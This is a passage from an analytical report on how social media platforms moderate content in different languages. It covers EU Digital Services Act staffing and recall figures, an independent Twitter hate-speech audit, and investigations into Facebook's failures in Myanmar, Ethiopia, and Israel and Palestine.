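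X did not break those figures down by language, and other sources can't supply the breakdown. *Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight platforms and found that software made the vast majority of them and applied them uniformly across the EU. But AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reports that none of the eight stated the language of the content. The public record therefore would not show whether a platform moderated German with excellent software and Estonian with hardly any.

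The simulation by Tonneau and colleagues does allow a comparison by language, and the results are unfavorable to X. In it, the staff in X's first report and the best publicly available classifiers together prevented an average of only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate in the six languages with reported staffing. Exposure fell meaningfully only in English, French and German, so the classifiers did not make up for the missing staff in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

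X's internal tools may be better than the public ones the researchers tested. Even with the public tools, X could have afforded more staff. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, preventing 80% of exposure would have cost about $21 million a year for German and about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for all English posts worldwide.

### Content without words

A second defence of small language teams is that much moderation work doesn't require knowing a particular language. YouTube, like Meta, has "agnostic" moderators for this work. It had 5,747 of them in late 2024, almost as many as it listed for all individual languages combined. TikTok's equivalent group, which reviews material such as profiles and photos, grew from 413 to 1,508 people in the first half of 2024.

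This is a good reason not to judge a platform's total effort in Estonian by its Estonian row, but it does not explain why languages differ. The remaining posts still need someone who can read them, and if the Estonian team is small relative to its share of posts, Estonian has fewer such people per post than German.

The agnostic category also includes some language work, because YouTube sends its agnostic moderators certain posts whose language it cannot identify. These posts are more likely to be in languages that its software handles badly. As a result, posts in under-served languages may go to moderators who cannot read them and then be reported as content that required no language skills.

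TikTok's language-agnostic group grew by 1,095 people while its English, German and French teams shrank by a combined 1,092, based on the numbers Kroet reports. TikTok may have reassigned those moderators or simply relabelled them, so the group's growth doesn't necessarily mean that total staff increased. The match could also be a coincidence, since other language teams changed too and one person can appear in several rows.

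### Translation and specialist teams

Moderators can also use machine translation, and X appears to have done this or something similar. Its October 2024 report shows that people removed violent posts in 19 official EU languages, but its two lists of moderators cover only 12. People therefore removed posts in at least seven languages for which X listed no moderators. Some of those posts may have contained violent images that needed no translation.

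*Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* tested whether translation changes how people judge posts. Participants decided whether neutral and objectionable posts, shown in Mandarin and in English translation, broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers judged the harm in the translated posts differently from native speakers reading the originals. The native speakers may not have applied the rules correctly every time, but they were reading what the author wrote. Translation tools have far more Mandarin text to learn from than Estonian or Maltese, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller in those two languages.

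Platforms can also pass a difficult post to another team. X says its moderators escalate potentially illegal posts to policy and legal specialists, some of whom know the post's language. This helps only when someone recognises that a post is difficult, and a moderator who can't understand a coded insult in Hungarian has no reason to escalate it. The Igbo video on Facebook got past several reviewers in this way.

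### What staffing figures cannot show

Even a perfect count of moderators per post would not show when they work. X describes its moderation as having "24-hour coverage", but one Bulgarian speaker on a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, and not at all during holidays or illness. A threat posted in Bulgarian on a Friday evening may have to wait until Monday for a moderator who speaks the language.

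About a third of the moderators in X's October 2024 report had been in their role for less than a year, but X did not break down experience by language. The experience table adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the stated total of 1,275.

More moderators also do not guarantee that a platform removes more harmful posts. In X's first report, German had the most moderators after English. At the time of the Twitter audit, Germany's Network Enforcement Act also allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal posts. Yet Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter had removed hateful German tweets no more often than hateful tweets in languages without such a law. The staffing figures date from a year after the tweets, so German may have had fewer moderators when people posted them. The researchers suggest another reason, which is that German authorities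 had fined platforms for faulty reports and procedures but not for leaving hate online.

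## What the accuracy figures show

Recall by language would better indicate how much abuse in Estonian a platform misses than its number of Estonian-speaking moderators does. Platforms had to include recall by language in the first harmonised reports, published in February 2026.

### The first harmonised figures

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* compared the reports of the eight largest social media platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country rather than language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown, probably because most of its content is visual.

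The paper contradicts itself about LinkedIn. In one passage it says that LinkedIn covered 22 languages, although the site's interface supports only 15 EU languages. In another it says that LinkedIn reported by country. The first version is more specific and so more likely to be right.

The platforms also reported overall figures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
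|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | probably 22 languages |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | by country |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | by country |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | by country |
| YouTube, adverts | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | not stated |
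| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | none |

Facebook's software had an accuracy of 1.00 but caught only about half of the content that broke a rule. YouTube's had an accuracy of 0.99 for user content but caught almost none of the violations.

### High accuracy with low recall

These combinations are possible because most posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break a rule. With Facebook's recall of 0.52, the software catches 520 of them and misses 480. With a precision of 0.96, it also wrongly flags about 22 harmless posts. That makes about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so the software is 99.95% accurate. Software that never flagged anything would make 1,000 mistakes and still be 99.9% accurate.

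Accuracy would therefore hardly change in a language where the software barely worked. If recall in Estonian were 0.10 and precision stayed the same, the software would miss 900 of the 1,000 posts, but its accuracy would still be 99.91%. Both accuracy figures are 1.00 when rounded to two decimals, as Facebook's figures appear to be.

At a recall of 0.52, the software misses 48% of rule-breaking posts on Facebook. Moderators remove some of these after users report them, but a missed post is less likely to reach a moderator who can read it when its language has only three moderators.

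*Disarranged Harmonization* gives no explanation from Meta or YouTube for their low recall. Meta may have accepted lower recall in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta describes "more targeted deployment of automated systems" as part of its effort to make fewer mistakes. Software set to act only at high confidence has higher precision but misses more violations.

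YouTube's recall of 0.0015 means its software caught about one in 670 items that broke a rule. A company could get such a result by counting only removals that involved no person, so that everything moderators removed after a software alert would count as missed. The result could also be a reporting error. The figure for adverts on the same site is 0.9996, so the two numbers probably don't measure the same thing.

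Meta also reports worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The EU figures are higher, at 0.96 for Facebook and 0.97 for Instagram, and put Instagram slightly ahead. Both sets may be right, because the worldwide figures cover all removals, including those by people. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That percentage is small, and accuracy is high, because nobody had any reason to remove most of the posts counted.

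### What platforms tested their software on

The three rates together also indicate how much of the tested material broke a rule. Call that share *v*. The software misses a share *v* × (1 − recall) of all items and wrongly flags a share *v* × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. All its mistakes are of these two kinds, so:

*1 − accuracy = v × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]*

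Solving for *v* gives very different results for different platforms. The ranges allow for rounding.

| | Share of tested items that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| Facebook | about 1% or less |
| YouTube, user content | about 1% |
| Instagram | less than 2% |
| LinkedIn | 3–11% |
| YouTube, adverts | 59% |
| Pinterest | 63–86% |
| X | 75% |
| TikTok | 95–98% |
| Snapchat | no possible value |

The calculation assumes that each platform used the standard formulas and worked out all three rates from the same items. If so, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube tested their software on something like ordinary user content. TikTok, X and Pinterest cannot have done so unless most posts there break the rules. They more likely used posts that users had reported, software had flagged or moderators had reviewed.

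TikTok's recall of 0.938 may then mean that its software caught 94% of the rule-breaking videos that TikTok found by any method. Videos that nobody noticed would be missing from the calculation, so Facebook could be protecting users better than TikTok despite its lower figure of 0.52. The problem matters most for small languages, where fewer users and moderators can notice rule-breaking videos.

Snapchat's rates are inconsistent with one another. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy cannot be below about 0.90, but Snapchat reported 0.84. It must have used different items for different rates, weighted the items differently or departed from the usual formulas.

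Platforms also seem to differ in which decisions they count as automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their transparency reports, yet *Disarranged Harmonization* found that they marked no entries in the DSA Transparency Database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its database entries as not automated, although it made almost all of those decisions on the day the content appeared. If companies define automation differently, their accuracy figures cover different sets of decisions.

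### Spam and threats in one figure

An overall accuracy figure for a language combines very different kinds of content. In the first half of 2025, 56% of the ordinary posts that Facebook removed automatically in the EU were spam. Software rarely needs to understand the words to detect spam, but it usually does to detect threats. Meta reports the number of removals for each type of content and how many were automated.

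| Type of content | Removals | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Suppose that in Polish, Facebook's software caught 90% of spam and 5% of threats, and that spam was 20 times as common as threats. Recall for the two together would be 86%. A regulator looking at that number would conclude that Polish speakers were well protected, even though the software had missed 95% of threats.

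### Countries instead of languages

To calculate recall for Polish, a platform has to know which posts are in Polish, including those its software took no action on. Snapchat said in its report that it does not generally track the language of content, or that the type of content makes this impossible, so it used countries as a substitute for languages.

This explanation is reasonable for a photo without text, but platforms can do more when there is text. Twitter attached a language label to every tweet, and Tonneau and colleagues used those labels to choose their samples. Such labels are sometimes wrong, but a platform can correct for the errors by having people check a sample.

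A country figure can hide a serious failure in the national language. Suppose that users in Estonia post 1,000 items that break the rules:

| Language | Rule-breaking items | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Russian | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| Estonian | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| All of Estonia | 1,000 | 825 | 82.5% |

The numbers are invented, but the problem would arise wherever people post in several languages. In Ireland and Malta, a country figure could be based almost entirely on English posts, and a total failure in Irish or Maltese would barely affect it. Country figures are useful for finding differences between national markets, but they can't replace the language figures that Article 42(2) requires.

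### Independent measurement on Twitter

The best independent evidence comes from the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues. Its main advantage over the platforms' figures is that the researchers chose the sample themselves. They started with a full day of tweets from September 2022 and randomly drew 30,000 original tweets in each of eight languages. They drew another 15,000 per language, favoring tweets with many likes, replies and shares, and took similar samples from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya.

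Three native or near-native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy. An insult that did not target a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic minority, counted as offensive. The lead researcher reviewed every tweet that at least one labeller had marked hateful. The labellers agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.50 overall, 0.36 for Spanish and 0.65 for Turkish.

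The researchers then tested how well existing software could find the hateful tweets, using average precision, which is higher when the software ranks hateful tweets above others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of tweets that are hateful. Five months after the tweets appeared, the researchers also checked which were gone. The table shows the results for the random samples.

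| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Average precision of best classifier | Hateful tweets gone after five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 | 36 (20%) |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 | 35 (23%) |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 | 17 (18%) |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 | 17 (22%) |
| German | 74 | 0.12 | 12 (16%) |
| English | 58 | 0.11 | 15 (26%) |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 | 9 (24%) |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 | 3 (9%) |

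Hate was about as common in Turkish as in French, but the software was far worse at finding it. In French it did about 50 times better than a random ranking, and in Turkish only about four times better. Disagreement among labellers is unlikely to explain the difference, since the Turkish labellers agreed with each other more than any others did. Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that scores text for abuse, ranked best in every language.

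Much of the difficulty came from tweets that were rude but not hateful. On average, these made up 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores. Software also flagged people who quoted hate speech to criticise it. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that can follow a written definition of hate speech. It caught many more hateful tweets, but only by flagging a large number of harmless ones. Newer models may do better, and platforms can use information the researchers lacked, such as an account's history.

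Detection clearly differed between languages, but the evidence that removal differed is weaker. English had the highest removal rate and Portuguese the lowest, but the Portuguese rate is based on only three tweets. The true rate could plausibly be 3% to 24% for Portuguese and 16% to 38% for English. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 to 26 percentage points or more between languages.

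In the 2026 paper's samples, 22% of hateful Arabic tweets disappeared, compared with 16% of German ones. The paper does not support the pattern described in an early account of the research. According to Hertie School's *Human-AI collaboration could improve the protection of social media users* (2025), Tonneau said in a talk that removal rates were higher in Germany, France and Indonesia, and lower in Arabic-speaking countries.

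Even the overall removal rate of 20% probably overstates how much Twitter removed, because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves, which the researchers could not distinguish from tweets that Twitter deleted. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's decision, explain fewer than half of the cases. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than other tweets, whereas more than half of scams disappeared. Twitter's transparency report for late 2021 presented hate speech as one of the categories in which it took the most action, but a platform can remove many hateful posts and still miss most of them.

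X's recall of 0.9865 for late 2025 is not directly comparable with these results, though it looks very different. The study covers one type of harm, in text only, on a single day before Elon Musk bought the company. X's figure covers all its rules and seems to come from a selected set of posts. X may have improved since 2022, but its figure cannot show this, because nobody outside the company knows how many harmful posts the test left out.

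### What auditors checked

Zornetta reported that four social media platforms lacked accuracy figures by language in the first round of DSA audits. By February 2026 two of them, Facebook and Instagram, had added figures for all 24 languages, while Snapchat and YouTube still reported by country.

The published findings from the first round concern missing figures and poor documentation, and they do not describe any test of whether the reported figures are right. Such a test would require people to label posts in each language, which is much harder than finding a gap in a table.

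Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) gives the company's response to the recommendations its auditor made in the second round. One recommendation concerns the availability of terms and conditions in the languages of the member states. None concerns Article 15, which creates the general duty to publish accuracy indicators. This could mean that the auditor was satisfied with the figures, or that it checked only that they existed.

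The third audit round is the first that can cover the harmonised figures. Under the DSA, platforms must publish an audit report within three months of receiving it. They may remove confidential information, but the European Commission expects them to visibly mark and justify each deletion. A description of how the auditor tested recall would help readers more than a statement that the platform complied.

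### What a regulator should ask for

Regulators cannot work out these error rates from the number of removals and appeals. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives the example of Meta's action against nudity and sexual content. In late 2024, the number of posts affected roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta was evidently making more mistakes, but outsiders could not tell how many more because many people never appeal.

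Davy, a former data scientist on the design company Canva's safety team, argues that platforms should publish precision, recall and prevalence (the share of content or views that breaks a rule). The harmonised reports now include precision and recall, but platforms can still calculate them from almost any sample.

A regulator could fix much of this by asking for counts instead of rates. For each language and each main type of harm, a platform would draw a random sample of posts, including those it had left up, and have people who read the language label them. It would then publish four numbers:

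- harmful posts that the software caught
- harmful posts that it missed
- harmless posts that it flagged
- harmless posts that it left alone

Anyone could calculate accuracy, precision, recall and the margin of error from these numbers. Readers could easily spot a figure based on three Portuguese posts, and inconsistent rates like Snapchat's could not occur. *Disarranged Harmonization* recommends that software check every report against the template before publication, which would also catch country figures given in place of language figures.

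Labelling takes the most work. To estimate recall to within about ten percentage points, a platform needs roughly 100 harmful posts in each language. At the average rate of hate speech in the Twitter study, 0.29%, finding them would take a random sample of about 34,000 posts. If three people read each post at 100 posts an hour, as Tonneau and colleagues assumed in their simulation, one language would take about 1,000 hours of work. Covering all 24 languages would require about 24 full-time workers for each six-month report. Platforms could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts with high classifier scores and adjusting the results, as long as they also sampled posts with low scores.

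Platforms could also report what share of the *views* of harmful posts their moderation prevented. In the Twitter study, two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11% accounted for 80% of all such reactions. Software that missed only that 11% would have a recall of 89% but still fail to prevent most of the exposure.

One objection is that people disagree about what counts as harmful. Facebook responded with a similar argument after independent experts it had commissioned recommended in 2019 that it publish precision and recall. Disagreement limits how exact the figures can be, but a platform can publish the level of agreement beside them, as the Twitter researchers did. Companies may also fill in a detailed form without revealing much. Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, warns that rigid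 templates can encourage "cosmetic compliance". It also calls for platforms to publish more of the underlying data and explain their methods.

The accuracy figures also depend on who labels the sample. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has begun using AI to help measure how common rule-breaking content is. This could make it practical to label large samples in every language. But if the AI that labels the sample misunderstands the same Estonian insults as the AI that moderates the posts, the platform will record those posts as harmless and overestimate its recall. Estonian speakers would still have to label part of the sample independently to detect the error.

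## Platform failures in Myanmar, Ethiopia, and Israel and Palestine

The language figures required by the Digital Services Act cover only the EU's official languages, so even complete, accurate reports would not have shown how platforms moderated Burmese, Amharic or Arabic. Most of what outsiders know about moderation in those languages comes from investigations that followed violence. Investigators interviewed staff, read internal documents or obtained company data, so they could trace particular failures to missing reviewers, missing software or unsuitable rules.

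### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. About 700,000 people fled. By then Facebook was the main source of news for many people in Myanmar. Mobile operators let customers use it without paying for data, and most phones sold in the country came with it installed.

*Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters special report (Stecklow, 2018), draws its early numbers of Burmese-speaking reviewers from messages that Facebook employees sent in a private chat group. Its 2018 numbers come from Facebook itself.

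| | Facebook users in Myanmar | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.2 million | 1 | 1.2 million |
| 2015 | 7.3 million | about 4 | 1.8 million |
| August 2018 | 18 million | 60 | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 18 million | 99 | 180,000 |

The four reviewers in 2015 worked in Manila and Dublin. Former reviewers told Stecklow that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, though Facebook said it set no quota. At that pace, four people could have checked one item a day for every 1,800 users. Other staff in Manila handled posts from Myanmar without knowing Burmese. One recalled telling Facebook that they could not read the language and leaving the problem for Facebook to solve.

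Users had trouble reporting posts because Facebook's reporting form was in English. Local activists helped the company translate it in 2014. After that, according to the Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), an account by activists who dealt with the company from 2012, only a small fraction of reports reached a reviewer, and the system often closed the rest with a notice that the post did not break the rules.

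Sawyeddollah, a Rohingya refugee, told Amnesty International (2022) that he had received such a notice after reporting a post as hate speech. He could not have known whether anyone had read his report. People who get this notice have little reason to report again, so Facebook receives fewer reports. In August 2018, Facebook product manager Su (2018) wrote in *Update on Myanmar* that users rarely reported bad content in Burmese. The activists say Facebook had used low reporting as an argument against them for years.

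#### Fonts and translation

Facebook's software couldn't make up for the missing reviewers. Computers store text as numbers, and most of the world uses the Unicode standard to match each number to a character. Most people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that assigns some of the same numbers to different Burmese characters, and the country began moving to Unicode only in 2019. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* explains that text written in one system looks garbled in the other. A classifier trained on Unicode text could therefore miss a slur typed in Zawgyi unless Facebook first recognised and converted the text.

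The font explains only part of the failure, because Facebook had no Burmese classifiers in 2017, according to the Myanmar Internet Project. Early that year, the company tried searching for listed slurs but ran into difficulties. Such lists can easily catch harmless posts. For example, "kalar", a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent, is also part of the Burmese word for camel.

Facebook's translation tool also failed on Burmese. Stecklow found a Burmese post from August 2017 that called for killing every "kalar" in Myanmar. The tool translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation does not prove that its detection software missed the post. But a reviewer who relied on the translation would have seen no call for violence.

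#### Rules that did not fit

More Burmese-speaking moderators would not have been enough, because some of the failures came from Facebook's rules. Activists reported posts that urged Buddhist nationalists to pick up bamboo sticks and attack a Muslim conference, but Facebook decided the posts did not meet its threshold for incitement. Its policy was to show false information to fewer people rather than remove it, even false claims that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques.

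Facebook also judged posts one at a time. When activists flagged a dangerous post, staff usually removed that copy and left the duplicates, which was a serious weakness in Myanmar, where most people shared posts by copying and pasting the text. Facebook restricted the monk Wirathu, a leader of the anti-Muslim movement, as early as 2015, but he kept returning with new accounts.

#### Years of warnings

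Facebook had repeated warnings about Myanmar. Htaike Htaike Aung, a co-founder of the Myanmar digital rights group MIDO, briefed its executives at conferences in November 2012 and October 2013. In November 2013 the filmmaker Aela Callan met Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, at the company's headquarters. She told Stecklow that Schrage did not put her in touch with anyone who could deal with the problem.

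In 2014 a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died, and the government temporarily blocked the site. The following year two people who worked in Myanmar gave talks at Facebook's headquarters. An employee asked one of them, Matt Schissler, whether a genocide of the Rohingya was possible, and he said yes.

Facebook still relied on volunteers during the violence. In June 2017 a Facebook manager told activists that staff reviewed user reports within six hours on average. The activists' data later showed a median of about 48 hours among reports that were reviewed. Posts they flagged in the evening waited longest because Facebook managed Myanmar from Australia, where it was already night.

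Facebook's regional policy director, Mia Garlick, conceded to Stecklow that the company had been "too slow to respond" to activists and academics.

#### The investigations and Facebook's response

In its 2018 report to the Human Rights Council, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar called for senior army officers to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It also described Facebook's response to hate speech as "slow and ineffective", although it said the response had improved in the months before the report. The mission regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech by country, which it considered essential for judging whether the company was doing enough.

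Facebook commissioned and paid for its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. For the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted around 60 people who were affected or knew the situation well, and interviewed Facebook employees. Most of the local people consulted considered Facebook's rules adequate but its enforcement poor. BSR did not audit Facebook's data or test how well Facebook's procedures worked.

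Facebook accepted that it had done too little in Myanmar before 2018. Its product policy manager Warofka (2018) reported in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that the company had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers by November 2018. It had also banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, and begun to remove false information that could lead to imminent violence.

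Warofka also cited figures as evidence of progress. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 items of hate speech in Myanmar and found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. This is a real improvement in detection, but the 63% doesn't measure how much of all hate speech Facebook found, because it leaves out hateful posts that nobody noticed.

Progress since then has been uneven. Internal documents described in The Star's *Hate speech in Myanmar continues to thrive on Facebook* (2021) showed that Facebook still had trouble detecting hate speech and false information in Myanmar.

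The most recent independent test is Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group found 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international law. It watched each post for a month, reported those that remained, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report. More than half of the posts disappeared before the group reported them, but over a third were still online at the end of the process.

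Facebook's rejections arrived at very regular intervals, and the group suspects that some reports expired before anyone read them. Activists had described a similar problem a decade earlier, but the group could not confirm its suspicion. The posts came from keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so the results do not give a removal rate for all hate speech in Myanmar. Some users may have deleted their own posts.

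### Ethiopia

A two-year war between Ethiopia's federal government and forces from the northern region of Tigray began in November 2020. Ethiopians speak more than 70 languages. Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya were especially important for moderation during the war, since much of the abuse of Tigrayans was in Amharic and Tigrayans mainly speak Tigrinya.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021. The Reuters article *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally* (Culliford and Heath, 2021) reported that in 2020 Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo. An employee who reviewed the company's detection systems that year found "significant gaps" in countries at risk of violence, especially Myanmar and Ethiopia. Facebook replied that it now had software for detecting hate speech in both languages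 and had hired more people who knew Ethiopia.

These documents are stronger evidence than a comparison of staff numbers because Facebook's own employees identified the missing tools. They also show that the company knew about the problem. According to an internal document from March 2021, reported by CNN, armed groups were using Facebook to incite violence against ethnic minorities in Ethiopia, and existing measures were not enough.

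In November 2021 Meta reported in *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* that less than 10% of the population used Facebook, which would be fewer than about 12 million people. It said its reviewers covered Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali, and that between May and October it had acted on 92,000 items of hate speech, 98% of which it found before users reported them. As in Myanmar, this percentage is a share of the hate speech Meta acted on, not of all the hate speech on the platform, and it may rise when users give up reporting.

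#### The killing of Meareg Amare

In October 2021, Facebook posts in Amharic gave the name, photograph and workplace of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, and accused him of crimes. His son, Abrham Meareg, reported the posts. On 3 November, gunmen shot the professor dead outside his home. Eight days later, Facebook told Abrham that it had removed one of the posts. Another was still online a year later.

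The failure occurred even though Meta had an Amharic classifier and Amharic-speaking reviewers by the time of these posts. A post that gives a person's address and accuses him of helping the enemy may contain no slur, so software trained on hate speech can miss it. A reviewer who knew about the war would have understood the danger but needed to read the son's report in time.

Amnesty International examined the case and the wider conflict in *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). It concluded that Meta had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans through ranking systems that spread hateful posts, poor moderation and slow responses to warnings. Amnesty relied on interviews, posts and the disclosed documents, but had no access to data on how many people in Ethiopia had seen the posts or why they saw them.

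#### The case in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher at Amnesty, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They sued in Kenya because a contractor in Nairobi moderated Ethiopian posts for Meta. They want the court to order Meta to hire more moderators, stop promoting violent content and pay well over a billion dollars into a fund for victims. They say only 25 moderators covered Ethiopia, in three languages.

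Meta responded that its rules banned hate speech and incitement, that it invested heavily in enforcing those rules, and that it was improving detection in Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. It also argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case, but in April 2025 the High Court ruled that it had jurisdiction. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether Meta had failed in its duties or whether the posts had led to the professor's death. If the case reaches trial, the petitioners could seek staffing and ranking records that Meta has never published.

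### Israel and Palestine

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, Facebook mainly failed to remove dangerous posts. In Israel and Palestine, it also removed too many harmless ones, and the more common mistake varied by language.

Clashes at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem and the threatened eviction of Palestinian families preceded an 11-day war between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts and restricting their accounts. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review, and Meta again hired BSR.

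BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (2022) used Meta's internal data to compare its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and its software flagged potentially rule-breaking posts at a significantly higher rate in Arabic. Meta left rule-breaking posts online more often in Hebrew. BSR did not publish the rates, so readers cannot tell how large these differences were.

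One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Arabic posts therefore faced automatic checks that similar Hebrew posts did not. The Arabic classifier also made mistakes, and BSR thought it was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for more common dialects. The classifier was trained on the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom did not know the dialect or its context, so it was likely to repeat their errors.

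Meta also did not always send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the relevant dialect. A count of Arabic-speaking reviewers would not have revealed this problem, because a Moroccan reviewer might misunderstand a Palestinian post and still count towards the total.

Other causes had little to do with language skills. Meta bans praise of organisations that the United States lists as terrorist, and many of these are Arab or Muslim. Instagram mistakenly blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, after a contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group.

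BSR found that Meta's rules and practices had unintentionally biased effects, but it found no deliberate bias against Palestinians. Each wrongful removal could add a "strike" to a user's account and reduce the reach of later posts.

Meta committed to carrying out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and part of another four. It said it would study six more and rejected one. It also launched a Hebrew classifier. Meta stated that its response was not an admission or acceptance of BSR's findings.

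After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the certainty threshold at which its software hid comments from the Palestinian territories. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (2023) reported that the threshold fell from 80% to 25%. With the lower threshold, the software would also hide more harmless comments. Meta described the change as a temporary response to a surge in harmful content. The newspaper also reported that Meta was not using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data.

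Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 complaints about Meta's removals and restrictions in October and November 2023 for *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). All but one concerned peaceful content in support of Palestinians. The group had asked the public for examples, so the complaints show that such mistakes were widespread but can't be used to calculate an error rate or make a fair comparison with Hebrew.

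### Did the failures cause violence?

Investigators have established that Facebook lacked Burmese-speaking reviewers and classifiers for Ethiopian languages and Hebrew. Showing that people were killed because of these gaps is much harder, because it requires evidence that the missing staff or tools would have stopped particular posts and that the attackers would have acted differently without those posts.

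The UN mission on Myanmar was cautious about how far social media had led to violence. In March 2018 its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). He was referring to public hostility. In its later report, the mission called the role of social media "significant" and said that the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed a thorough, independent examination.

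BSR used the UN's principles for business, which distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it through a product or service. It concluded that Facebook was directly linked to incitement by its users but had neither caused nor contributed to it. The legal blog Opinio Juris called the assessment "anodyne" in *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Amnesty International later concluded that Facebook had substantially contributed to the harm suffered by the Rohingya. The distinction matters because under these principles a company that contributes to harm should help to provide a remedy. Neither BSR nor Amnesty measured how many attacks better moderation would have prevented.

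The strongest reason to doubt that better moderation would have prevented the atrocities in Myanmar is that the army carried out most of them. The UN mission found that its troops acted under a single command, and soldiers ordered to burn a village did not need Facebook posts to persuade them. But the army did use Facebook to win public support. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 and the army's part in spreading hate speech through them. Moderation might have weakened the army's campaign for public support without stopping its military operations.

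The link between posts and violence is easier to trace in Mandalay in 2014, where a specific false rumour preceded riots by civilians. Removing the rumour faster could plausibly have helped. The killing of Meareg Amare is similar because the posts identified him and gunmen attacked him within weeks, but no published evidence shows that the gunmen had seen the posts.

#### The role of ranking

Facebook's software decides which posts people see first, and it has favoured posts that attract reactions. According to the Myanmar Internet Project, activists designed stickers in 2014 that users could post under hateful messages to object to them, but Facebook's ranking system treated the stickers as a strong sign of interest and showed the messages to more people.

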